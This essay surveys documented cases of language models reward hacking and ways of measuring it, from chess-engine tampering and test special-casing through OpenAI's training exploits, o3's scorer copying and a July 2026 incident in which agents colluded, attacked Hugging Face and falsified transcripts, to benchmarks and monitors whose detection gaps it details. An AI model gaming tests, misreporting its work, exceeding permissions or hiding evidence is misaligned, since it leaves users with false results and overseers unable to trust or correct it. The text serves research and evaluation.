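Bondarenko and colleagues at the research group Palisade gave language models the task of beating a chess engine that was far too strong for them, and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. According to the survey of reward hacking cases, o1-preview and DeepSeek's R1 sometimes replaced the engine with a dummy or overwrote the board with a winning position. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* (2025) reports that Palisade observed hacking in 36 percent of runs with o1-preview and 88 percent with OpenAI's later model o3, but in none with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

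A model might well have treated this task as a puzzle. The instructions told it to win and to "take a look around", and honest play had no chance of success. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* tested how much the wording mattered by repeating the experiment with small additions to the instructions. These are the shares of runs in which another model, acting as judge, found that the player had hacked the game or tried to:

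| Instruction | o1-preview | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 16% | 72% |
| Original plus a request not to cheat | 0% | 12% |
| Original plus a request to win at all costs | 41% | 76% |

The request not to cheat didn't define cheating, but it still greatly reduced tampering. This behaviour alone is evidence that the models knew tampering was cheating without being told. The result also supports the puzzle objection, because a model can know that something is called cheating and still think the user doesn't mind it in this task. The objection is less convincing for the 12 percent of runs in which o3 ignored the request. In one of them, o3's journal recorded a plan to look for "loopholes that let us force a win programmatically" instead of outplaying the engine.

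In the repeat of the chess experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet hacked only when told to win at all costs, and then in 4 percent of runs, but it also exploited coding tests. The system card that Anthropic published with the model in February 2025 has a section on the problem titled "Excessive Focus on Passing Tests". The model occasionally returned the values that the tests expected instead of writing a general solution, which is known as special-casing. Sometimes it changed the tests to match its code's output. *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that user testing had missed the behaviour because it was infrequent in normal use.

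The special-casing usually came after several failed attempts at a general solution, particularly when the tests conflicted or covered awkward cases. In one example from the survey, the model made a training script seven times faster and tried to improve it further. When its changes failed some checks, it inserted fixed values that passed them.

The model tried a general solution first, which suggests that it recognised what the user wanted. This evidence is circumstantial, because a model could have learned to try general solutions and then fall back on fixed values without ever representing the second step as illegitimate. Reading the model's reasoning might not have settled the matter, because Anthropic had found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought often left out things that influenced its answers. The case belongs at the upper end of the silent grade. It matters for the chronology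 because, according to the survey, Anthropic traced the behaviour to reward hacking during training. A developer's normal training had apparently taught a released model to exploit tests, without any researcher intending it.

### OpenAI's training run

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the most clearly stated exploits, which they had seen while training a reasoning model more advanced than o1 or o3-mini. The model's programming tasks required it to make all of a project's unit tests pass. GPT-4o read the model's reasoning and actions during training and flagged suspected hacking.

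Two exploits spread to nearly every training environment. In one, the model ended the program before all the tests had run, which the environment wrongly counted as success. In the other, it wrote code that triggered an instruction to skip tests. Once the model discovered such an exploit, training quickly reinforced it, and its use fell only when staff fixed the flaw.

Other exploits depended on a weakness in a particular task. The model decompiled and copied a reference solution that the developers had forgotten to remove. It wrote code that read the expected values from a test file. When a common data library produced an error, it wrote a stub to replace the library, then deleted or stubbed out 19 other files until the tests passed.

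The model's reasoning often described the exploits openly. Before using the early exit, it wrote that a real implementation would be hard and that ending the program would satisfy the tests, and added, "This is unnatural but tests might pass". After failing repeatedly on another task, it wrote "Let's hack" and returned the error codes the tests checked for. "Let's hack" could be programmers' slang, but the earlier remark is difficult to read as anything except recognition that the solution was not what the task called for.

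These exploits also match the setting of the 2022 forecasts better than any earlier case. They happened during training, they earned a high reward by passing the tests, and the researchers had not designed the training run to teach cheating. If a knowing exploit must meet all of those conditions, the first well-documented one was reported in March 2025. The exploits themselves happened somewhat earlier, since the researchers observed and analysed them before publishing the report.

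The researchers could identify nearly all instances of the two widespread exploits afterwards by searching the code. A monitor that saw both the model's reasoning and its actions had caught 95 percent of them, while one that saw only the actions had caught 60 percent. The reasoning therefore usually contained information about the exploit that was less obvious from the actions, so remarks about hacking were unlikely to be random commentary, although this doesn't prove that they caused the model's actions. Baker and colleagues argue that for oversight it matters more whether the text allows a reader to predict misbehaviour than whether it reproduces the whole reasoning process. Whether the text is complete matters more when the question is what a model knew.

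The published examples are also a biased sample. The monitor found them by reading the model's reasoning, so it was most likely to find exploits that the model had described there. The examples show that the model described some of its exploits during training, but they don't show what share.

Nothing in these examples suggests selective exploitation. The model wrote down its plans freely, whereas a model trying to avoid detection would have had reason not to if it was aware that anyone was reading them.

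### METR's questions to o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reported similar behavior from o3 in tests. On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Its program searched the scoring software's memory for the correct answer, returned it, and disabled a step needed to measure the running time accurately. In another case, o3 changed the meaning of "equal" so that any answer would match the correct one. On a third task, involving programming contests, it replaced the evaluator with one that always reported success.

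o3 explained these methods in comments in its own code. In an attempt from METR's earlier, pre-release assessment, which the survey quotes, it called copying the scorer's answer a "cheating route". METR could not see o3's hidden chain of thought, so it arranged a check with OpenAI. METR wrote instructions for a classifier, and OpenAI applied it to 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then shared the reasoning from the 15 most suspicious cases and from 10 others chosen at random. METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning did concern reward hacking and closely resembled the explanations in o3's visible output. These are therefore stated exploits.

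After o3 had produced a plan to exploit one of the tasks, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention. o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. All ten answers concerned the same plan, so they show that o3 judged that plan consistently, but not that it would have admitted to other exploits.

On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its exploits *were* in line with the user's intentions. This limits the finding, because METR's count of reward hacks probably included some that o3 did not regard as hacks. It also makes the admissions more credible, because o3 would have answered "no" every time if it had been agreeing with any question that sounded critical.

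An answer given afterwards still may not reveal what the model represented when it acted. For o3, besides the admissions, there are comments and hidden reasoning from before or during the exploits. But METR did not publish a case-by-case comparison, so the published evidence doesn't show how often an admission and an earlier statement concerned the same act.

METR itself raised the objection that models may treat its tasks as puzzles in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge. To test this, METR gave o3 the fine-tuning script task on which o1-preview had faked its results, and added one of four instructions. One told o3 to solve the task in the intended way, one told it not to cheat, one told it not to reward hack, and one presented the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences. METR ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 described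 a plan to hack in its first response.

With the original instructions, o3 planned to hack in 80 percent of runs. With one of four instructions added, the figure ranged from 70 percent, for the version about scientists, to 95 percent. Differences of this size mean little with 20 runs per version, since 70 and 80 percent are only two runs apart. None of the four additions seems to have had a clear effect.

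This makes the puzzle objection much weaker for this task. If a model is told not to cheat and plans to copy the reference model anyway, it is hard to argue that it thought the user would approve. METR's human testers earned money for high scores on similar tasks, but METR knew of only one instance in which a person had cheated in the way that the models did. The objection still has some force, because METR thought that o3 could probably tell that the story about scientists was artificial, and o3 might have behaved differently if it had believed the consequences were real.

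Two smaller studies repeated parts of this test. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs* reduced the fine-tuning task to a single prompt and found that o3 hacked in 98 percent of runs with the original wording. It kept hacking under nearly every variation, except when specifically told not to copy the reference solution. In December 2025, a participant in a BlueDot AI safety course ran the full task ten times, and o3 hacked every time. Telling it to train its own model instead of copying the reference made no difference, but when the participant added that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification, o3 hacked in only 3 of 10 runs.

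The last result is the closest these tests of o3 came to showing selective exploitation. Describing what the user wanted had no effect, but threatening a penalty had a large one, as one would expect if o3 cheats according to the consequences. However, the sample was small, and a single model judged which runs counted as hacking. Besides introducing a risk, the sentence about disqualification told o3 that the task had rules and that someone enforced them, which may have changed how o3 understood the task. A proper test would keep the rules and the penalty the same and vary only the chance of getting caught.

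o3's usual conduct points away from selectivity. METR found that the model was open about its methods and that its exploits generally left code that failed in obvious ways. Someone who wanted only evidence of knowledge could hardly ask for more, but a model that was trying to avoid detection would have been more careful.

### First appearances by grade

The table groups stated exploits by what the model recognised in its reasoning and how the case arose. The dates are publication dates, so some of the conduct occurred earlier.

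| Grade of evidence | First case | Date | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | Among reasoning models, o1-preview on a security task | September 2024 | No evidence of recognition; simpler agents had hacked rewards since at least the 1990s |
| Stated: mentions the grader | GPT-3.5 Turbo, trained on flawed tasks by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues | May 2024 | The model may have thought it was following instructions |
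| Stated: recognises the act as unintended, in an experiment built to elicit it | Claude-family model, trained by Denison and colleagues | June 2024 | The tasks led up to the behaviour by design |
| Stated: recognises the act as unintended, in a developer's ordinary training | OpenAI reasoning model, observed by Baker and colleagues | March 2025 | The monitor favoured exploits that the model had described |
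| Admitted afterwards | o3, questioned by METR | June 2025 | Ten answers about one plan; o3 defended its conduct on some other tasks |
| Selective | No clear case; the nearest is o3 under threat of disqualification, in the BlueDot replication | December 2025 | Ten runs, and the threat may have changed how o3 understood the task |

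## Judging whether it came early, on time or in another form

Cotra and Ngo tied their forecasts to capability and gave no dates, so whether the cases of 2024 and 2025 came early depends on how capable the models of those years were and how capability is measured. One could measure it against the forecasters' own idea of general AI or by METR's time horizon, which has the advantage of being a number, although neither forecaster used it.

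### Measured against general AI

In the current version of their paper, Ngo and his co-authors define AGI as AI whose general cognitive skills let it match or outperform people across many kinds of real-world mental work, such as writing software, formulating new scientific theories and running a company. Ngo had placed deceptive behaviour in the phase just before models clearly reach that level.

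The first models to knowingly exploit graders were well below near-human capability. o3 could rewrite the software that scored it, but METR's tests put its level at programming tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. Measured by capability, knowing exploitation came early, which counts against treating near-human capability as a precondition for it.

Some situational awareness appeared even earlier. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 correctly answered 85 percent of a set of questions from Ngo and his co-authors about models' architecture and training. That version came 18 months before o1-preview invented its list of references. Answering questions is only part of situational awareness, though, because a model may know such facts without using them.

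The newest models are harder to judge. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the leading companies were completing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They did much worse at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result from METR's November tests, in which METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful. General AI could be called close or already here if the test is software work, but not if the test includes "running a company".

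### Measured in hours of human work

To estimate a time horizon, METR runs a model six times on each of its tasks, most of which come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the time a skilled person needs for a task, the predicted chance of success has the form

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log h-\log t)}},$$

where *β* governs how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h* the chance is one half, so *h* is the horizon. It measures how difficult the work is, and models usually finish much faster than people do. The comparison is also with a newcomer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens the human benchmark to a new hire or freelancer, who lacks the background knowledge of someone already on the project.

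The figures below for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Those for the later Claude models are METR's corrected estimates, which Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces from METR's data file as of October 2026.

| Model | Release | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 19 minutes | — |
| o1 | December 2024 | 38 minutes | — |
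| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5 to 55.1 hours |

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the task set behind these figures. In November 2026, it published results from a set with longer tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

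The forecasters named no time horizon, so these figures alone can't show whether knowing exploits came early or late, but they do show how far the first cases were from later capability. Going from o3's two-hour horizon to a 40-hour week takes a little over four doublings. That would take about a year and a half at the rate METR estimated for models since 2023, one doubling every 131 days. METR reported the week-long horizon 19 months after o3's release. If week-long tasks are a fair stand-in for the capability Ngo had in mind, o3's exploits came less than two years early.

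Time horizon is a rough stand-in for capability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), a statistical check of METR's method, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI systems, and that difficulty rises steadily beyond 30 minutes. The horizons of GPT-4 (about 4 minutes) and o1-preview (19 minutes) both fall within that flat range. The two models were therefore closer in capability than their horizons make them appear, and most of the rise in difficulty came after o1-preview, which makes the first exploits look earlier. Horizons also vary with the type of work. METR (2026) found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which a model operates a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

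Reward hacking also distorts the measurement of capability. METR normally counts cheating runs as failures, so it underestimates a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, METR's time-horizon estimates ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how it counted those runs, and METR considered none of them robust.

### Measured by the calendar

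In August 2022 Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. A reader who expected knowing exploits to arrive alongside transformative AI would have expected them around 2040, some 15 years later than they came. This reading makes the timing forecast look most wrong, but it assumes a link between the two events that Cotra never stated.

Capability has also grown faster than Cotra expected, even in her recent forecasts. In January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured time horizon at about five hours, she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would reach 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of exceeding about 40. Seven weeks later METR had measured Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called her software forecasts "much too conservative". In November METR reported a time horizon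 of a working week, which is at about the upper end of her range, although METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. Her error is more telling because she already worked at METR and knew its measurements well.

Cotra's 2040 median for transformative AI could still be right, because she meant an explosion in science and technology, and week-long software tasks with checkable results do not amount to that. But much of the apparent 15-year error in dating the exploits arose because capable models came sooner than she expected. The forecasters had expected knowing exploits from such models. Judged by capability alone, the exploits came perhaps one or two years early.

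### Misled people and beaten tests

The exploits also took a different form. Cotra had focused on models that mislead people, but in the clearest cases from 2025, models tampered with tests. She had expected heavy penalties to discourage tampering, which assumes that someone notices it. In the OpenAI training run that Baker and colleagues described, the widespread exploits kept earning reward until staff fixed the flaws.

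There is a good case that this is still the phenomenon she and Ngo described. Ngo and his co-authors count bugs in a training environment among the flaws that a model may exploit, alongside people's biases and blind spots. A test suite that tries three parcels and a reviewer who skims the code have the same defect. With either one, training rewards work that only looks right, and a model that knows what goes unchecked can exploit this.

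More recent evidence suggests that models learn something broader than how to beat unit tests. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 to hold certain beliefs about what users, developers and the grading algorithm each preferred, then tested what it did when those preferences conflicted. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favoured the grader, and did so more as training progressed. Rogero also describes a study of transcripts from real coding work, in which the research organisation Transluce found high rates of agents overstating their success to users or weakening the processes meant to check their work. Nearly 2 percent of the transcripts in one collection contained severe cases.

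The opposing argument is that automatic graders are much easier to fix than people's blind spots. A programmer who finds a gap in a test suite can close it, and the exploit no longer earns reward. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, it removed 15 and updated 53, partly because some had been easy to reward-hack. But if everyone who rates a model's answers holds the same false belief, as in Cotra's example of the medieval Church, none of them will report the error.

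Developers may be able to change a model's inclination to cheat as well as the tests. After the July 2026 incident described below, OpenAI built an evaluation that checks whether a model given a difficult or impossible task exceeds its permissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so 48 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. A drop that large is hard to reconcile with the view that exploitation is an unavoidable by-product of capability. But OpenAI designed the test around a known failure, and exceeding permissions is only one kind of misconduct.

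The repair argument is strongest for individual flaws and for work that is easy to check. Rogero shows with several cases from 2026 that when developers close one route, agents often look for another. Rogero also cites a finding by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's language models, that reward hacking becomes more common as coding agents outgrow the programs that check them. A test suite for a week-long project can have gaps that nobody knows about, which puts its designers in much the same position as Cotra's human raters. Cotra and Ngo were right that rewards would have exploitable flaws and that models would come to understand them. Cotra was wrong about which flaws would matter first, so the early cases are easier to repair than her story implied.

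### Exploits that depend on the risk of detection

Claim 2 concerns the strict form, in which a model decides whether to cheat based on the expected risk of detection. Selective behaviour alone doesn't establish this. Ngo and his co-authors mention a 2001 experiment in which digital organisms evolved to stop an unwanted behaviour during evaluation and resume it afterwards. Selection produced that pattern without any understanding by the organisms. For a language model, researchers also need evidence that an expectation about detection caused the difference in behaviour, and the mostly open exploits of 2025 didn't provide it.

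By early 2026 there were more signs of concealment. METR reviewed incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its progress report that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. The behaviour METR counts as deceptive includes choosing an approach because it carries less risk of getting caught. Cotra's story ends with egregious action to gain lasting power, but METR knew of no agent that had taken such action outside artificial scenarios.

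GPT-5.6 Sol went further. METR reported in June 2026 that the model's misconduct included cheating and attempts to tell another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR also observed it reasoning about the evaluation it was in. This establishes awareness and a willingness to hide things, but not the strict form, because a model can cover up an act afterwards without having based its decision to act on the chance of discovery. METR described the misconduct as fairly overt and found that somewhat reassuring, since OpenAI had been able to catch it.

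The closest case came a few weeks later, in July 2026, when OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and other models, on a security benchmark called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. The benchmark's makers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

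*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports what three outside researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the agents' messages and reasoning. Within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct string for any task. They held it back because they had concluded from the benchmark's published description that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who had not obtained the string in the intended way. They then looked for ways to make an illegitimate result look legitimate, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, since they already had the answers.

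As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had not built the check the agents expected, and submitting the string would have succeeded. This makes the incident unusually good evidence on the strict form. The agents had a working exploit and withheld it. No actual check could have taught them to do so during the run, so they must have withheld it because they predicted detection.

They also knew they were exceeding their instructions. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was "outside intended scope" but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Only a handful considered alerting OpenAI, and none did. Some agents tried to falsify their own transcripts. The investigators found successful falsifications, all minor, in about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated.

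These agents still only partly fit the 2022 definition. A situationally aware reward hacker behaves well most of the time, whereas these agents spent days on unauthorised projects and wrote about them freely. They were trying to get past an automated scorer and made little effort to hide from people. The definition also concerns training, while this was an evaluation. Training may have contributed, since Rogero writes that OpenAI's models had misused an internal system for more than two months before the attack and that OpenAI kept training them after discovering it.

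The investigation also had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, had more than a thousand very long transcripts to review, and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. One of the researchers, Cotra, had made the forecast that such a case would help confirm.

If an automated scorer counts as the supervisor, the strict form therefore first appeared, in part, in July 2026. By then the best models could do work that takes people days, and METR could barely measure their time horizons. That is close to the stage at which Ngo expected such behaviour, so it came roughly on time relative to capability, although about 14 years before Cotra's median date for transformative AI. No known case yet involves human supervisors and a model that otherwise behaves well, though successful cases would be hard to find.

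### What Cotra says now

In August 2026, Cotra wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) that she had begun the investigation with a fundamentally mistaken picture of the incident. She had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and wanted to steal the answers. The scale, the messaging and the attempts to manipulate logs surprised her. Until then, she wrote, investigators had not seen agents try to cover up their misbehaviour in sophisticated ways. Six months earlier, a typical publicly known reward hack involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file.

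Another finding that surprised her fits poorly with her 2022 essay. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and many helped their peers when this didn't improve their own results. An agent that played the training game purely for its own reward would have protected its own score. The agents' concern for the group fits better with Turner's view that training instils various goals that happened to accompany reward.

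Other parts of the incident are closer to what she described. In 2022 she acknowledged that a developer might catch a premature, clumsy attempt before a model became more careful, and she now calls the attack a "major warning shot" that may be the last. She judged it more than halfway from the hacks of six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She also expected that by early 2027 the leading agents would be able to set up their own covert operation inside an AI company. She thought the July agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky, but easily could have been if they had aimed to fool human investigators instead of the scorer.

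## Measuring a hacking rate

The cases so far show what models can do, but finding out whether newer models hack more often requires comparing rates. To produce a rate, testers choose tasks, run the model on them, search the runs for hacks, review what the search finds, choose a total to divide by, and estimate the error. A different choice at any step can change the published percentage by a factor of several, even for the same model.

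### A benchmark that makes cheating easy

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) tested coding agents on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems, in a setup that made cheating easy. Each agent could read, edit and run everything in a folder containing the problem statement, a solution template, a script that ran the tests, and a file with the tests and their expected answers. The researchers withheld 30 percent of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents.

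The researchers classed copying the expected answers into the program, or tampering with the tests, as reward hacking. They put "heuristic solutions" in a separate category, for programs that handle many inputs but don't solve the general problem, for example by returning 0 for every large input because 0 is usually right. A programmer who is stuck might submit such a program in good faith. Including heuristic solutions raises the rate for Anthropic's Claude Code on well-specified problems from about 2 percent to 23 percent.

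Nine of the problems had faulty tests, which rejected valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. OpenAI's Codex hard-coded answers on four of those nine and on one of the other 145. Gabor and colleagues reported the two groups separately because an agent can hardly pass some of the faulty tests without hard-coding. If they had combined the groups, the overall rate would have depended on how many faulty problems the collection contained.

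### High scores, hidden tests and edited files

The simplest way to detect hacking is to read the runs with the best scores. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, METR looked for runs by o3 with impossibly high scores and read them. This finds only hacks that worked. METR found far more when it read every run in the three groups of tasks where it had confirmed hacking, because many attempts had failed. The method also doesn't work on tasks where honest runs can get the top score. Many tasks in HCAST, METR's broader set of software tasks, are scored only as pass or fail, so a successful hack gets the same score as an honest success.

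Hidden tests, usually called held-out tests, catch programs, such as the table of postage prices, that work only on the tests the model could see. In EvilGenie, 14 submissions from three commercial coding agents passed all the visible tests but failed at least one hidden test. On review, seven were hacks, three were heuristic solutions, and four were legitimate programs that were too slow or missed an unusual case.

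Hidden tests also missed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions, which passed because the tests covered too few kinds of input. Some programs hard-coded only a few answers and failed even the visible tests, so a study that examined only successful programs would have excluded them.

*SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, turns hidden tests into a measure of hacking without reviewing individual runs. It defines the reward hacking gap as

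$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}},$$

where each *s* is the share of tests that a program passes. A program that passes 95 percent of the visible tests and 70 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 25 points. According to Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the SpecBench researchers found that deliberate exploits were rare and that most of the gap came from programs whose features failed to work together. The gap is therefore a reasonable measure of how much visible tests flatter a program, but a poor measure of knowing exploitation.

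Better hidden tests are hard to write. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a language model to write deliberately wrong solutions to 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repairs to real software. For 14 of the tasks, at least one wrong solution passed the full official test suite. Rajan then had a model write extra tests to catch what the official ones missed. Of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result, 65 rejected the correct solution. A tester who used such tests without checking them would mistake many honest solutions for hacking.

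A third automatic check looks for changes to the test files. It is easy to run and catches the crudest tampering, but it misses an agent that reads the answers from a file without changing it. The check also raises false alarms. In six cases in EvilGenie, Google's Gemini deleted the test script after solving the problem correctly, apparently because it had learned to clean up after itself. In another case, Gemini altered the script, partly by removing its time limit, but then submitted a program that passed the original version. Gabor and colleagues counted the alteration as a hack and the deletions as lesser misbehaviour, but others could reasonably classify these cases differently.

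### Tests that an honest program fails

With all these detectors, someone still has to judge whether a suspicious program is a hack. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) largely avoids that problem by making honest success impossible. It takes tasks from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench and changes the tests to contradict the written specification. In one version, a single test requires the wrong value, like the mistyped postage test. In the other, a new test contradicts an existing one, like two tests that require different prices for the same parcel.

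The researchers instructed models to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. A model that passed had almost certainly broken these instructions, so they used the pass rate as the cheating rate, with 0 percent as a perfect score.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and some could still be passed without cheating. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered test suite on the original correct solution and on the unchanged code. They discarded the suite if either passed, which removed 8.8 percent of the single-value alterations and 3.4 percent of the contradictory ones. LiveCodeBench has no standard solutions, so they could not run this check there.

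The design produces few false alarms, but it misses every attempt that fails. A model that tries and fails to special-case the tests receives the same score as one that stops and reports the fault. Gabor and colleagues had seen such failed attempts in their own data and suggested that ImpossibleBench was probably missing some too.

Applying a cheating rate from ImpossibleBench to ordinary work is also risky, because a model can usually succeed honestly there. Even on impossible tasks, the rate depends heavily on the model's instructions and tools. On one set of tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time with loose instructions and 1 percent with the strictest. On another set, where its instructions were already strict, its rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when Zhong and colleagues gave it a way to hand the task back to a human.

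### Monitors

Most large studies rely on monitors because people can't read thousands of long transcripts. EvilGenie tests fairly carefully how well these monitors work. Gabor and colleagues reviewed a submission by hand if any of five judge models flagged it, if it passed only the visible tests, or if the agent had edited a test file, which gave them 27 cases to review. They compared several judge models with the human verdicts on 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, including 12 confirmed hacks.

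On the well-specified problems, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the hacks that reviewers had confirmed. GPT-3.5, a much older model, missed four. On the faulty problems, GPT-5 raised two false alarms and missed two hacks, mostly in debatable cases. The hidden tests added very little to the judge's findings. But twelve hacks are too few to rank the better judges. People also reviewed mainly what a detector had flagged, so a hack that every detector missed would have counted as honest work.

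Contest problems are also short, and monitors do much worse on longer work. Every pass on an impossible task is a known cheat, so those transcripts are a good test for monitors. In *ImpossibleBench*, monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheats on contest problems. On repairs to real software with many files, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 percent and the stronger Claude Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 percent. In one missed case, an agent wrote the correct code, saw a test fail, and reversed the code to satisfy the test. It described the change as keeping the software compatible with older versions, and the monitor accepted it.

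Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *RH-Detect*, found a similar weakness with a wider range of data. They gave six language models about 5,000 responses from six public datasets and asked for the probability that each response was a hack. With the same cut-off for all six, the models wrongly flagged between 2.2 and 35.3 percent of honest responses. The four strongest models that completed the whole test were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on the two datasets of long runs with tools than on the other four. The datasets also differ in subject and in how their makers labelled them, so transcript length may not be the only cause.

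Honest failure can be mistaken for hacking. Kezendirane built a simulated office task in which an agent reconciles delivery records and sees a score, the share of orders on its list that it has marked complete. The agent can raise the score by marking unfinished orders complete or by removing difficult ones from the list. An agent that does all the work but enters wrong quantities can end up with the same score and the same real progress as one that cheats. To tell them apart, Kezendirane undid the suspicious step and recalculated the score. In one example, all the agents had a perfect visible score and had done half the work correctly. The recalculated score fell to one half for each cheating agent and didn't change for the honest one.

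Small monitors couldn't reliably distinguish exploit attempts from honest failures. With one prompt, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model caught 13 of 14 exploit attempts but also flagged 20 of 35 honest failures. With another, it flagged no honest failures but caught only 4 exploit attempts. Google's more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite caught 9 and flagged one honest failure. A simple program that looked for the two known exploits did better than both models, catching all 14 attempts with one false alarm.

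Such fixed rules can only find exploits that someone has thought of. Kezendirane also tested the monitors on a new exploit, in which the agent added easy orders that weren't required to the list to raise the share it had completed. Gemini usually described this correctly but flagged none of the 25 new examples, even with a prompt that defined manipulation by its effect on the score. The Llama model, given the full record, flagged all 25, but its explanations described things that had not happened. If models move to unfamiliar exploits, a monitor that was excellent at catching old ones may start reporting a lower hacking rate because it misses the new ones.

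### Asking the model and reading its reasoning

Testers can also ask a model whether it cheated, though o3's mixed answers to METR suggested that this would not work reliably. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, examined the question more systematically in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In its security tests, a model has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string while attacking only a defined target and following a set of rules. AISI counted going outside these limits as cheating, and every model it tested cheated at least some of the time.

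When AISI asked the models about runs in which they had cheated, the models did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often described the act but said it was allowed. AISI thought some of these answers might reflect a real misunderstanding of the rules. Self-report is therefore a poor way to detect cheating, and in some of the runs AISI counted, the models may not have known they were cheating.

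The models' chains of thought were not a reliable guide either, because they often contained no reasoning about the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 chooses how much to write before each step, and it rarely wrote anything before the action that AISI had classed as cheating. AISI also lacked full access to the reasoning of two OpenAI models and left them out of this part of the analysis. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. Those cases are strong evidence that the model knew it was cheating, but counting them would miss every exploit that a model carried out without writing about it.

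Access to the chain of thought helps a monitor more with some hacks than with others. It helped a great deal in the OpenAI training run that Baker and colleagues studied. In METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 labelled transcripts, it made little difference to how well monitors recognised reward hacking. METR suggested that a hack usually leaves traces in the code itself. But METR found its examples partly by looking for abnormal scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", which favours the hacks that are easiest to see.

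### Estimating the hacks that nobody found

If two detectors search the same runs, the overlap between their findings gives a rough idea of how much both missed. METR compared two detection methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), a model from October 2024. It checked unusually high scores and separately had Claude 3.7 Sonnet look for cheating, then confirmed the hacks by hand. Both methods found the same two hacks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone found two more, and the score check alone found one, for a total of five.

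Biologists use the same reasoning, known as capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a second catch has marks. Here the monitor found four hacks, and the score check had found two of them, or half. If the score check finds half of all hacks, then its own total of three is half of the true number, which would be six:

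$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{4 \times 3}{2} = 6,$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers that each method found and *m* is the number that both found. One hack would have escaped both methods.

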